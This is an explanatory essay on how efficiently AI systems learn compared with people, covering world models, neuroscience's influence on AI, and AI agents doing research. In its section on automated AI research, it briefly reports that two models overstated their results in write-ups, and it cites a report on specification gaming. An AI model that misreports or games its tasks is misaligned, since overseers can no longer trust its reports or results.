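Dreamer 4 was the first program to learn to obtain diamonds from recordings alone, but it did so in only about seven of 1,000 hour-long games (0.7%). Experienced players take 20 minutes on average. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of games and an iron one in 29%. It also relied on a fixed series of prompts to specify each task. Even so, imagination clearly helped, especially with the harder items. An imitation program built on Gemma 3, a model pretrained on much more data, made an iron pickaxe in only 11% of games.

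Another result is more relevant to sample efficiency. Hafner and colleagues trained the world model on all the video but included the players' actions for only 100 hours of it. Depending on the measure, the model's predictions of what actions would do improved 85% to 100% as much as they did with a full set of action records. When the model received actions from only one of Minecraft's three worlds, it still got 76% to 80% of that improvement in the other two. The model learned mostly from watching, and needed only a small amount of information about actions to make that knowledge useful.

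Dreamer 4's world model had a memory of only 9.6 seconds and sometimes lost track of the player's inventory. It also predicted the game at a very fine level. A 20-minute search for diamonds takes about 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. People plan such a search in larger units, such as "find some iron", but Dreamer 4 got these units from its prompts. A world model called H-JEPA, which LeCun's company AMI Labs released in October 2026, makes predictions at several levels. Science and Technology Daily reports that it raised the success rate of planning in simulated mazes from 18% to 73%.

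Hafner now runs a robotics company and lists no version of Dreamer after the fourth, but other researchers have extended the approach. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the approach to three Dreamer-style programs while they are in use. The Zenke Lab's *New paper* (2026) describes a version that doesn't reconstruct images, because reconstruction can make a model concentrate on details irrelevant to the task.

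Reinforcement learning for language models has mostly not used learned simulators, because running a program or checking a sum takes little compute and gives an exact answer. That has begun to change. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Ding, 2026) describes language models that predict how a software environment will respond to an agent's action. Training agents in these simulations produced larger gains than training in real environments alone.

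Building this simulator took more than 10 million records of agents at work, so a world model still requires data. But it can reduce the extra data needed to learn each later skill if the same model is useful for many skills.

### Whether imagined experience counts

Byrnes thinks these savings are irrelevant when comparing people with AI, for the same reason that he counts all of AlphaZero's self-play games as experience. In simulated robot-control tasks, EfficientZero V2 considers 32 imagined states before each action. For 100,000 actions, it considers 3.2 million imagined states, so counting them would make its experience 33 times as large. Byrnes thinks the brain does model-based reinforcement learning too, so he isn't dismissing planning.

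But people also rehearse mentally. They can work through a problem with several steps before acting, and hippocampal replay suggests that much rehearsal happens without deliberate effort. Byrnes answers that mental replay displaces new experience, which is a fair point about daydreaming but not about sleep, when people sense little anyway.

People could conceivably rehearse this much. Imagining 32 steps for each step of a two-hour game would take 64 hours at normal speed, or about three hours at 20 times normal speed. But nobody has shown that people rehearse on this scale, and Byrnes doubts that they do so unconsciously.

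Counting only real experience measures how much contact with the world a learner needs. To measure how much a learning rule gets from each example, we also have to count imagined examples, for people as well as programs. EfficientZero V2 is about as sample-efficient as a person in many simple games when only real experience is counted, but much less impressive when imagined examples are included, though no one can yet calculate the equivalent figure for a person.

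### Learning by watching and by acting

In all these systems, engineers decide when the program observes, acts and imagines. Dupoux and colleagues propose an architecture that would make these decisions itself. System A learns by observing, System B learns by acting towards a goal, and System M controls which of them learns, and from what.

Suppose a toddler is given a toy with a lever that plays music. Another child is already pressing the lever, so the toddler watches, and System A learns that music tends to follow. The toddler can't tell from watching whether the lever causes the music or the other child is pressing it in time with a tune. Because the toddler remains uncertain, System M switches from watching to acting. System B tries the lever, and the result gives System A the evidence it lacked. Then an adult catches the toddler's eye and points to a switch on the back. System M treats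 the look and the gesture as signs that the next thing is worth learning, perhaps from a single demonstration. Later, during sleep, System M disconnects the senses and muscles and replays the day's events.

System M works only from signals that are simpler than the sights and movements themselves. These signals measure uncertainty and surprise in the other systems, and indicate whether something evolution has made important, such as a face, is present and whether the body is tired or in pain. System M's output opens and closes connections between the senses, memory and the two learning systems.

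The most questionable part of the proposal is its claim that System M's basic rules are fixed at birth. Dupoux and colleagues admit this may seem extreme, since people learn how to study at school. They reply that a fixed rule such as "learn from someone who is addressing you" can let people acquire learning strategies that are not innate. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because its defenders could attribute almost any learned strategy to a fixed controller.

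### How much choosing can save

Choosing what to observe can reduce the data a learner needs by a factor that grows with the size of the problem. For example, a toy might have a dial with 64 positions and play music from some position upwards. A child who tries the middle position, then the middle of the remaining range, and so on, finds the starting point in six attempts. A child who sees random positions needs 96 observations on average, because they must see both the first position that plays and the silent one just below it. With 1,024 positions, the numbers are 10 and 1,536. If an adult points to the right position, the child needs only one observation.

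The advantage depends on a prior, because halving works only if the child already suspects that the music starts at some point and then continues. Without a good guess about the kind of rule, a learner can't tell which experiment would be informative.

Babies favour informative experiences. *What Children Can Teach Us About Building Better AI* (MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, 2025) describes a study in which 144 babies watched animated animals, most of them repeated and a few new. The babies looked longer at the new ones, in a pattern that matched a mathematical model of rational exploration. In other research that Dupoux and colleagues review, infants paid most attention to sequences of intermediate complexity, which are neither too predictable nor too chaotic to learn from.

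Adults also benefit from choosing what they learn from. Markant and Gureckis (2014) had some adults learn a category by designing their own examples, and showed the same examples to other adults. When a single feature determined the category, the people who designed the examples learned faster than those who only saw them. Examples seem to help most when they answer a question the learner already has in mind.

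Children also draw conclusions from what a teacher leaves out. Bonawitz and colleagues (2011) gave preschoolers a toy with several hidden functions. When an adult deliberately demonstrated one, the children explored less and found fewer of the other functions than children who had no lesson. They apparently assumed that a helpful teacher would have shown them anything else worth knowing. This assumption makes learning efficient when the teacher is thorough, but otherwise it can lead children to miss things.

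Language models have done worse at organising new material for themselves. In a 2025 experiment, people and language models learned from the same unfamiliar examples. The people generalised well, while fine-tuned models mostly did not. The most successful people had worked out a compact representation of the material. Models given the examples in context did as well as the people who hadn't worked one out. These models could match the most successful people when the researchers supplied the representation, but they didn't form it themselves.

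Newer models are much better than earlier ones at choosing informative actions. The best now work out the games in ARC-AGI-3 in about as few actions as people do, so they must be choosing useful experiments, at least in small artificial worlds.

### What already works

Many parts of the proposal exist separately, and some already work together.

| Part | In working systems | Still a design |
|---|---|---|
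| System A | Models pretrained on text, images and video | A model that gathers its own training data throughout its life |
| System B | Reinforcement learning in games, software and robots | Fast learning from scratch in an open-ended physical world |
| A and B together | Dreamer and EfficientZero V2 | Free switching between watching and acting, without a schedule set by engineers |
| Choosing what to learn from | Programs that request the most informative labels or replay their most surprising memories | The same controller choosing among the senses, memory and teachers |
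| Choosing how to learn | Programs that decide how long to plan; agents that choose between reading, testing and asking | A controller that also decides when and how to change the weights |

Imitation is a good test of how well the parts work together, because a child who watches someone press a lever has to translate another body's movements into their own. Engineers often avoid this problem by steering the robot themselves to record demonstrations. Science and Technology Daily reports that a newer system, Motubrain 2.0, lets a robot attempt an unfamiliar task without retraining after it sees a video of a person doing it.

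In March 2026, Dupoux and colleagues wrote that fully autonomous learning systems with a broad scope were probably decades away. They suggested comparing how many attempts AI and people need to learn a new video game, and how many hours of exposure they need to learn a language. Models have since roughly matched people on the number of attempts in ARC-AGI-3's small games, which makes "decades" look doubtful, but they still need more hours of exposure than people to learn a language.

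## What neuroscience has given AI, and how missing algorithms might be found

Dupoux and colleagues based their design on how children and animals learn. AI researchers have borrowed from biology before, and the results give some indication of whether brains are a good place to look for missing algorithms. *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (Zador, Richards and colleagues, 2022) called neuroscience an important driver of AI progress. But on a podcast hosted by Middlebrooks (2024), Zador described transformers, the networks behind language models, as "almost a counter-example".

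### Where four ideas came from

The evidence for a biological origin is strongest for convolutional networks. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the cat's visual cortex that responded to an edge in one place, and others that still responded when the edge moved slightly. Kunihiko Fukushima's neocognitron of 1980 alternated layers of these two types, and in 1989 LeCun and colleagues trained a similar network with backpropagation. Biology supplied the local connections and the layers, but not the rule that every position uses the same weights. Neurons in different places have no known way to keep their synapses identical. In the earlier example of a 224-by-224 image, local connections alone cut the number of weights from 2.5 billion to about 450,000, and sharing weights across positions cuts it to nine.

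Temporal-difference learning came partly from psychology. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto extended a 1972 theory of conditioning, in which animals learn from surprise, to predictions that unfold over time. The method also had an engineering precedent in Arthur Samuel's 1959 draughts program, which adjusted its rating of a position towards the rating it gave after looking further ahead. The match with dopamine recordings, found in the 1990s, confirmed the idea after it had already been developed.

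Experience replay also appeared first in engineering. Long-Ji Lin proposed it in 1992, two years before Wilson and McNaughton's recordings of sleeping rats. His reason was that a robot's experience is hard to obtain, so it makes sense to reuse it. DeepMind still called the method "biologically inspired" in its 2015 Atari paper. Biology may have encouraged DeepMind to use replay, but the invention didn't depend on it.

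Attention, the central operation in a transformer, took little from biology beyond its name. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced it for translation in 2014, because earlier networks had to compress a whole sentence into one fixed-length list of numbers. With attention, a network scores each word of the original sentence for relevance and takes an average weighted by those scores. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* describes transformers as strikingly unlike brains, since they have no internal dynamics and cannot tell time.

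None of these ideas gave AI a rule for changing individual connections. Biology's clearest contribution to sample efficiency was a prior about images, and engineers made it much stronger than the biological version.

### How the fields parted

The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026) presents neuroscience and AI as fields that have grown apart from common roots. It is an interview with David Sussillo, a computational neuroscientist who has spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs. AI may help neuroscience more than neuroscience helps AI in the short term, but AI researchers may still have something to learn from neuroscience in the long term.

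Marblestone writes in Asterisk that optimism about drawing on the brain for AI probably peaked with DeepMind's 2013 Atari program. By around 2020, he says, many researchers had accepted what Sutton called the "bitter lesson", that simple general methods with enormous computation beat hand-crafted details, including details copied from brains. Scaling laws for transformers then gave them a way to make progress without neuroscience. Yet temporal-difference learning, which Sutton helped develop, began with theories of animal learning.

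*Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (Duarte, 2026) found a similar pattern in citations. The connection between the fields is real and growing, but narrow. Neuroscience mostly takes tools from AI, and much of what AI takes from neuroscience is classical concepts. A commentary in The Transmitter objects that citations may miss the influence of people who moved between the fields. The objection is reasonable, because an engineer who trained as a neuroscientist may use an idea without citing anyone.

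Murray's *The promise of NeuroAI* quotes the cognitive scientist Sam Gershman, who argues that the structure of a problem will always constrain an algorithm more than the brain does. Engineers are paid to solve the problem, and their solutions often turn out to be good models of the brain. Replay is a good example. The argument is weaker for problems that engineers have had little reason to solve, such as learning from very little data when text was plentiful. The record of what AI has borrowed from neuroscience also reflects how little anyone knew about brains. If AI has borrowed mostly old concepts, the newer findings may be useless to engineers, or engineers may not have tried them.

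### What a wiring map shows

A wiring map, or connectome, records which neurons connect to which, and where. To make one, researchers cut tissue into extremely thin slices and image them with an electron microscope. Jain and Lichtman (2026) explain in *From Pixels to Minds* that to trace a wire, researchers must distinguish it from its neighbours in the same plane and from those just above and below, which would blur together in a thick slice. Software then follows each wire from slice to slice.

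In 2024, researchers published a map of the fruit fly's whole brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections. Maps of the mouse brain still cover only small pieces. The Allen Institute and its partners reconstructed a tiny piece of mouse brain and also recorded the activity of some of its neurons, so researchers can compare what a cell does with what it connects to. Eon's *Brain emulation so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence* reports that the company has scanned 1.81 cubic millimetres of mouse brain and currently scans one cubic millimetre a month. A mouse brain is roughly 500 cubic millimetres, so scanning all of it would take about 40 years at that rate, and a human brain would take about 100,000 years, though Eon expects to speed up.

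A wiring map is a snapshot, so it cannot show a synapse changing. It also leaves out most of the chemistry that determines when that happens. Biologists published the worm's wiring in 1986, but it did not reveal a general learning rule.

A snapshot can still rule out some possibilities. Bartol and colleagues (2015) looked in a rat's hippocampus for pairs of synapses joining the same two cells on the same dendrite. The two synapses in such a pair have had nearly the same history of activity on each side. They were almost identical in size, which suggests that this history largely determines a synapse's strength. The differences were so small that synapses could have about 26 distinguishable sizes, enough to store about 4.7 bits each. The researchers had only ten pairs, but a large map contains many more.

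Wiring maps are better at revealing priors. Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) built a network from the wiring of 64 cell types in the fly's visual system, then set its unknown properties by training it to detect motion. Its simulated neurons behaved much like real ones had in 26 earlier studies, so the map and the task together were enough to predict what many cells do.

Other groups now use the fly's wiring as a design for AI. The network in *From the Drosophila Visual Connectome to General-Purpose Computer Vision* (2026) identifies 99.34% of handwritten digits with 80,608 parameters, about 140 times fewer than ResNet18, a standard image network. But ResNet18 is far larger than this task requires, since LeCun's group reached about 99% in 1998 with 60,000 parameters. The fly-based network also needs more arithmetic than ResNet18, and having few parameters doesn't mean it learns from few examples.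 The paper proposes changing the sparse wiring, the loops and the signs of the connections one at a time, which would show whether any of them helps.

*A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (2026) extends the approach to the entire brain, and *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026) argues that the wiring is useful by itself. These networks use the fly's architecture but not its way of learning. To find out whether the architecture reduces the amount of training data needed, researchers would have to compare it with a shuffled version of the same wiring, using training sets of several sizes.

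### The case for mapping more

Marblestone writes in Asterisk that he wants large brain-mapping projects because testing Byrnes's theory without a more unified map would be "something of a fishing expedition". With a map of the mouse brain as complete as the fly's, researchers could trace the routes from the hypothalamus and brainstem to the cortex and striatum.

This method suits the hypothesis, because a wiring map can show where training signals go, but not what each synapse does when they arrive. If the missing ingredient is a learning rule, researchers would need other measurements as well as the map. The Transmitter's *Solving intelligence requires new research and funding models* calls for recordings of every cell in a brain during complex behaviour, and for maps that label the molecules involved in plasticity. It estimates that each such effort would cost perhaps $100 million and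 proposes an institution with at least $1 billion to start. Some funding is already committed, with the Astera Institute's *Neuroscientist Doris Tsao joins Astera to lead its new neuroscience program* (2025) announcing more than $600 million over ten years to study how the brain produces intelligent behaviour and conscious experience.

Private investors are also paying for this research. Flourish, a company founded in 2025 by Thomas Reardon and Rob Williams, raised $500 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026). Jeff Bezos provided about a fifth of the money. The company is setting up a laboratory with electron microscopes and plans to study cortical columns, small vertical groups of neurons that may be the cortex's repeated circuit. It reportedly expects a breakthrough within five years.

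Flourish describes its goal as finding the brain's "core algorithm", but its published target is for power use. Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish* (2026) puts the target at 20 to 50 watts, about as much as a laptop uses, and reports that the company has not yet shown a working system that matches its ambitions. A model could meet the power target and still need trillions of tokens of training data. Flourish's nearer-term plan, a model for consumer devices that keeps learning, is more relevant to the search for missing learning algorithms.

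Catalio Capital, one of Flourish's investors, also lists the neuroscientist Joshua Vogelstein as a co-founder. Vogelstein helped build a network from the wiring of a fly larva. The connections between its 3,000 neurons stayed fixed while the layers around them learned. The network identified 98% of handwritten digits but only 58% of small colour photographs. The larva's wiring is evidently usable, but these results are far from showing that it contains a core algorithm.

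A company can also pursue data efficiency without examining brain tissue. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* that Flapping Airplanes raised $1 billion in October 2026 to train AI with less data and computation. Investors valued the company at four times its January valuation.

### Rerunning the outer loop

Engineers could instead search for algorithms as evolution did, by testing many learners and keeping what works. Dupoux and colleagues propose to find System M's rules and the starting states of Systems A and B together, through bilevel optimisation. In general form, such a search has two nested parts:

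φ* = the φ that gives the highest average of F(θ<sub>T</sub>, e) over environments e

θ<sub>t+1</sub> = U<sub>φ</sub>(θ<sub>t</sub>, x<sub>t</sub>)

The second line describes one lifetime. The learner has weights θ<sub>t</sub>, receives experience x<sub>t</sub>, and updates its weights by a procedure U. The inherited settings φ determine both that procedure and the starting weights θ<sub>0</sub>. The first line describes evolution, which searches for settings that improve F, the learner's performance at the end of life. Using many environments favours settings that help a learner adapt, because knowledge of one environment would not help in the next.

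The compute a search needs is the number of lifetimes multiplied by the compute for each. A billion-parameter model that reads 200 million tokens once needs about 1.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations. Testing a thousand candidates in each of a thousand generations would take 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which is feasible, at about twice the compute used to train Chinchilla. With 100 trillion parameters, roughly one for each synapse in a brain, the same search would take about 200,000 times as much compute as training Chinchilla. Researchers would have to search with small learners and hope that the result still works in large ones.

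DeepMind has shown that a limited version can work. Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, had a computer find its own reinforcement learning rule:

1. A game-playing network outputs its choice of action and several predictions. The researchers gave most of these predictions no fixed meaning.
2. A second network, the meta-network, examines a stretch of play, including the rewards and the first network's predictions at later moments. It outputs a target for each action choice and prediction.
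3. The first network changes its weights to move towards those targets.
4. After a number of such updates, the outer loop works out how different targets would have led to more reward, and adjusts the meta-network by gradient descent.

In temporal-difference learning, by contrast, a person decides that the network should predict future reward and writes the formula for the target. The discovered rule learned to use later predictions in the targets for earlier ones, as temporal-difference learning does. Some of its predictions also responded to coming events that an ordinary value estimate does not capture, such as the player becoming uncertain about what to do.

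| Test | Had the search used these games? | Result against hand-designed rules |
|---|---|---|
| 57 Atari games | Yes | Better than all published rules, including MuZero's |
| ProcGen (16 games with changing levels) | No | Better than all published rules |
| NetHack (a long and difficult dungeon game) | No | Equivalent to third place in a 2021 competition |

The ProcGen and NetHack results matter most because the search could not have fitted the rule to those games. A second search on 103 games and other environments produced a rule that also did well on additional unfamiliar tasks, which suggests that using varied environments in the search helps.

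The search for the Atari rule used surprisingly little play, about as much as three ordinary experiments on the 57 games. But an ordinary experiment gives each learner 200 million frames per game, or more than 900 hours, so the search did not select for rules that learn in two hours, as a person does. It also measured the effects of changes to the rule over only about 20 updates at a time, because tracking them over a learner's whole lifetime would have taken too much memory. A curiosity reward whose benefits appear years later would be very hard to find this way. The search did find better targets for learning, but backpropagation still turned those targets into weight changes, so the result does not address the brain's supposed advantage in credit assignment.

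### Letting AI do the research

AI agents can also run the outer loop as researchers do, by suggesting an idea, testing it and deciding what to try next. Unlike evolution, an agent can use the reason for a failure to choose its next experiment. Two tests from October 2026 seem to give conflicting results on how well this works.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method that matched a recent human-designed one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

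Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* tested how well models choose experiments on eight open-ended research tasks. The models designed the experiments and drew conclusions, while the same coding agent always ran the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computation 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 recruited experts on each task, so it would need about 43 hours of processor time where that expert needed 100.

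Both results can be true because choosing well among known experiments is different from thinking of a new one. If a training recipe has 20 known adjustments, a researcher who finds the best one in four trials is more efficient than one who needs nine, but searching the list faster won't lead either of them to a method outside it. The results also use different standards of comparison. The recruited experts were individuals working on a set task, whereas Epoch AI chose a method that had already succeeded, out of everything the field had recently tried. Most human researchers would also fail to invent that method on request.

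TasteVal also used a fixed coding agent, so a model could not lose a good idea through a bad implementation. Implementation seems to matter, since two newer models in Epoch AI's test already knew about the human method and did better, but still did not fully match it. The models themselves may also account for some of the difference. Opus 5.5 is newer than the two that scored 15% and 2%, and efficiency on TasteVal has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

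A contest in training small language models shows the same split within one task. The company Prime Intellect had agents try to cut the number of training steps a model needs from 3,290 towards the human record of 2,600. If every step uses the same amount of text, the record uses 21% less data. The company cut off internet access because earlier agents had focused too much on existing entries. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 did far better than the other models at choosing experiments, running them carefully and interpreting noisy results. Yet no run produced a fundamentally new method, and the successful techniques all resembled published ones.

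However, AI models are beginning to invent methods as well as adjust existing ones. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that, in a contest to train an image classifier quickly, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 gained mostly by shortening the training schedule, while Fable added ideas of its own to a stronger starting solution. Recombining known ideas can also lead to major advances. The neocognitron and backpropagation both existed before LeCun's group combined them.

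Open-ended questions remain harder. When Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two unpublished research questions, the agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* attributes this to a lack of creativity and judgement, which better training might fix. It warns that even then, the need for computing power and real-world experiments could limit progress. A search for a more sample-efficient learner could partly avoid these limits, because each trial uses little data. An agent can test a new learning rule on 10 million words in a short run. It would take much longer to find out whether the rule still saves data in a frontier model, or in a robot that has to learn for years.

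## Whether missing ideas or scale limit progress toward general intelligence

A search for a better learning algorithm can succeed only if one exists, and the search matters most if AI can't become generally intelligent without one. One argument that such an algorithm exists is based on the human brain, and another is based on how people learn mathematics. A third argument is that more data and computation can never make up for the lack of such an algorithm.

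### The brain as an existence proof

Byrnes treats the human cortex as proof that researchers have missed something important about learning. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A human brain becomes generally competent from the experience of one lifetime.
2. No AI system becomes as competent from the same experience.
3. The brain therefore uses a learning algorithm that AI researchers have not replicated.

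People clearly become generally competent within a lifetime. Byrnes also makes a larger claim, that a single brain design invented farming, science and rockets without modification. But those inventions were the work of many people. Rocket engineers learn from records of what many earlier people tried, so a rocket draws on far more data than one lifetime's experience.

No AI system tested so far has learned grammar as well as people do when trained on only as many words as a child hears, but nobody has given a model the rest of a child's experience.

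The conclusion depends on what counts as a learning algorithm. If two learners have the same experience but end up with different abilities, they must differ in something else, such as their size, initial wiring, training signals or learning rule. If "algorithm" covers all of these, the argument is sound, but it establishes little more than that brains and current AI have different designs. If it means only the learning rule, the argument works only if nothing else explains the difference, which nobody has shown. On the most generous assumptions, size and better training recipes would still leave people ahead by a factor of 60 to 600, and inherited priors could account for part of the remaining gap.

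Byrnes adds that the cortex has about 100 million repeating units, and that no theory of how they work has produced a simulation with practical uses. This shows that nobody understands the cortex, but the cortex could still be running a known algorithm that researchers haven't recognised because the tissue is so unfamiliar.

### Learning mathematics without an evolutionary history

Sutskever tried to rule out inherited knowledge as the explanation. The argument he gave Patel can be set out like this:

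1. If a skill mattered to our ancestors for millions of years, an inherited prior could explain why people learn it quickly.
2. Mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have supplied such a prior.
3. People nevertheless learn them quickly and reliably.
4. So people "might have just better machine learning, period".

He accepts that evolution may have given people a great deal for vision and movement. He says that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive, despite having spent most of his time in his parents' house.

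Evolution cannot have prepared people for programming, but the brain can reuse older abilities for new skills, which the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene calls neuronal recycling. He and Marie Amalric found in 2016 that when professional mathematicians judged advanced mathematical statements, they used brain areas that also respond to simple numbers, and made little use of language areas. Infants and many animals can compare rough quantities, so some of the foundations of mathematics are probably very old. Ivanova and colleagues reported in 2020 that reading code mostly engages a brain network that people use for many kinds of difficult problems. This fits Sutskever's view better, because it suggests that programming relies on a general ability.

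Culture has also shaped these skills to suit human learners. People designed programming languages for other people to read, and Hindu-Arabic numerals replaced Roman ones partly because they make arithmetic easier. In a 2008 laboratory experiment, Kirby, Cornish and Smith had people learn made-up names for moving coloured shapes, then taught each person's answers, mistakes included, to the next person. After ten rounds, the languages were much easier to learn, although nobody had set out to improve them. People have revised mathematics in this way for thousands of years, and a language model has to learn notation that they adapted to human brains.

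How quickly people learn mathematics is also debatable. Pupils who have an hour of it every school day for 12 years get more than 2,000 hours of teaching, and many still leave school unsure about fractions. But pupils need far fewer practice problems than a model does.

The argument makes a detailed prior about mathematics unlikely, but it allows a general one, such as an expectation that hidden rules are simple and that large problems break into smaller ones. Sutskever says only that the advantage is probably not "a complicated prior". The experiment with cellular automata showed that a general readiness to look for rules can speed up learning in unrelated subjects. To test whether the human advantage comes from a prior or a better learning rule, researchers could give an ordinary network better starting weights, then give a network with random weights a better learning rule. If the starting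 weights produced most of the improvement, the human advantage would look more like a prior.

Sutskever thinks people show that better learning is possible, and says he has ideas about the principle involved but can't discuss them. He also says neurons may do more computation than researchers think, in which case a machine might need much more computing power to learn as people do, even with the right principle.

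### Whether general intelligence requires fast learning

Even if the brain has a better algorithm, AI might not need it. Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, argues that it does:

1. General intelligence requires the ability to learn new skills quickly from little data.
2. Current AI methods lack this ability, and scaling them up will not supply it.
3. Scaling up current methods will therefore not produce general intelligence.

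Bouchard's main example is AlphaStar, the StarCraft II program. Bouchard credits it with 60,000 years of self-play and generously allows a professional player 23 years of practice, equivalent to 16 hours a day from birth to age 35. By these figures, the professional learns about 2,600 times faster. Using the lower estimate of 13,300 years of self-play reduces this to about 580 times.

Whether a system must learn quickly depends partly on how we define skill. Bouchard argues that having a skill, in the ordinary sense, includes being able to adapt when conditions change. AlphaStar might beat a professional in a best-of-five match but lose a best-of-100 match played over a month, because the person would study how it plays and AlphaStar would not change. This is a good reason to count adaptation as part of competence in contests against people, but adaptation matters less for tasks like translating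 a manual.

Sutskever also puts learning at the centre, but draws a different lesson from it. He points out that no human being has general intelligence if that means already being able to do every job. He imagines a superintelligence as something like an extremely able 15-year-old who knows little but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Its copies could learn different jobs at the same time and combine what they had learned, which people cannot do. On this view, a fast learner would be more powerful than a system with a long list of skills, though a system with a long enough list could still replace most workers.

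The claim that scaling cannot supply fast learning has become harder to defend. In *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* (2025), Bouchard lists hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability, and says language models have made no progress on any of them. One example is MuZero, which learned 57 Atari games but could not play a 58th. Frontier models can now work out unfamiliar games in about as few actions as people, without changing their weights. This is progress on at least data efficiency and generalisation, but it is unclear how much of it came from scale, because developers also improved their methods and training data.

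Others shared Bouchard's doubt that scaling would be enough. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* cites a 2025 survey in which 76% of AI experts thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling would lead to general AI. Sutskever told Patel that 100 times more scale would make a difference but would not transform everything. He called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and expected a new age of research to follow. The survey and the interview predate the results of 2026.

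### Spreading the cost of slow learning

Companies can afford to train a very inefficient learner if enough people use it. In the Dwarkesh Podcast essay on data, Patel imagines a person who has to read every public code repository on GitHub before becoming a competent developer. Nobody would pay to train that person, because they could then work on only one project at a time, whereas a model can use the same training in billions of sessions.

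The training cost per use is the cost of teaching a skill divided by the number of times anyone uses it. Suppose training a person to do a task costs $50,000, and teaching a model the same task costs $50 million. If the person then does the task 10,000 times, their training costs $5 per use.

| Times the model does the task | Model's training cost per use |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | $5,000 |
| 10 million | $5 |
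| 1 billion | 5 cents |

With these figures, teaching the model costs 1,000 times as much as teaching a person, but the model is still cheaper for any task that customers need more than 10 million times. Including the cost of running the model and the person's wages, which this calculation leaves out, would usually increase the model's cost advantage.

Amortisation works less well for rare tasks and for tasks that change before the developer recovers its costs. Byrnes's example is running a restaurant. To train an AI to do this, a developer might collect emails and files from many successful owners or build a simulated restaurant, whereas a new owner opens a restaurant and learns by running it.

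Some of the necessary data does not exist. Bouchard points out that almost no recordings of psychotherapy exist because of privacy rules, and that few outsiders see high-level business negotiations. Reinforcement learning can make up for missing examples only if a model already has some chance of finding a good answer and there is a way to recognise it. In therapy, the result of a session may not be clear for months.

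Patel therefore expects AI to automate common office work without learning as efficiently as people, but would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than now. For jobs that change constantly, AI companies also plan to automate AI research first, then have the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. If that works, the lack of fast learning may not block progress toward general intelligence, even if general intelligence requires it, because AI systems that learn slowly would have found the algorithm for learning fast.

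Bouchard says AI can't invent general AI, because people would first have to invent an AI that can invent things. This objection holds only if no such AI already exists.

### The bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton used the history of AI to argue for relying on scale. Researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had repeatedly built human expert knowledge into their programs. This helped at first, but programs with less built-in knowledge eventually overtook them by making better use of growing computing power. Sutton concluded that researchers should prefer general methods that keep improving with more computation, and named search and learning as the two that seemed to do so without limit.

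Sutton wanted researchers to look for better general learning algorithms, though people often cite his essay "The Bitter Lesson" against the idea that AI is missing one. The essay's lesson counts more heavily against EMPA, a program that learned video games quickly because its designers had given it a language for describing such games. It also counts somewhat against copying many innate human rewards, though a few general ones, such as curiosity, would be consistent with it.

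Sutton later became a critic of language models. In a September 2025 interview with Patel, he said it was an open question whether they were an example of the bitter lesson, because they absorb enormous amounts of human knowledge as well as using enormous computation. In his view, a language model learns to imitate what people say rather than to predict what will happen to it, and it has no real goal by which to judge whether an action was right. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models.

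Reinforcement learning weakens Sutton's case against imitation, because it lets a model learn from the results of its own actions. This is close to what he recommends, and it has driven much of the recent progress. However, people usually choose the tasks, and the learning normally stops when the developer releases the model, so his case for continual learning still holds.

### What AI achieved in 2026

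In November 2025, Bouchard asked why language models had generated trillions of tokens without any correct and novel ideas in any scientific, technical, medical or academic field. Bouchard doubted that a million times more data and computation would change this, but a year later language models had produced many such ideas.

| Result in 2026 | What the AI did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian conjecture (July) | Claude Fable 5 helped find a disproof | Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, gave it the problem after a colleague suggested it |
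| Zeros of the zeta function (August) | Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but found a new related result | Two mathematicians worked out how it related to earlier research |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis (October) | An internal Claude model found the core of Anthropic's refutation | Nothing, for the core algorithm |
| Riemann hypothesis (November) | Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the proof | Alpöge guided the search for months |

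Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* describes Claude's work on the Jacobian conjecture during the World Cup final. The August result came from Anthropic, where Claude wrote up its own findings and recommended that a human number theorist check them.

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some combination of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions with up to three variables each. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that the time needed to solve it must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Anthropic's *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method whose time grows more slowly. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis separately, with a computer-checked proof. Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days, so people could understand and improve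 on what the AI had found.

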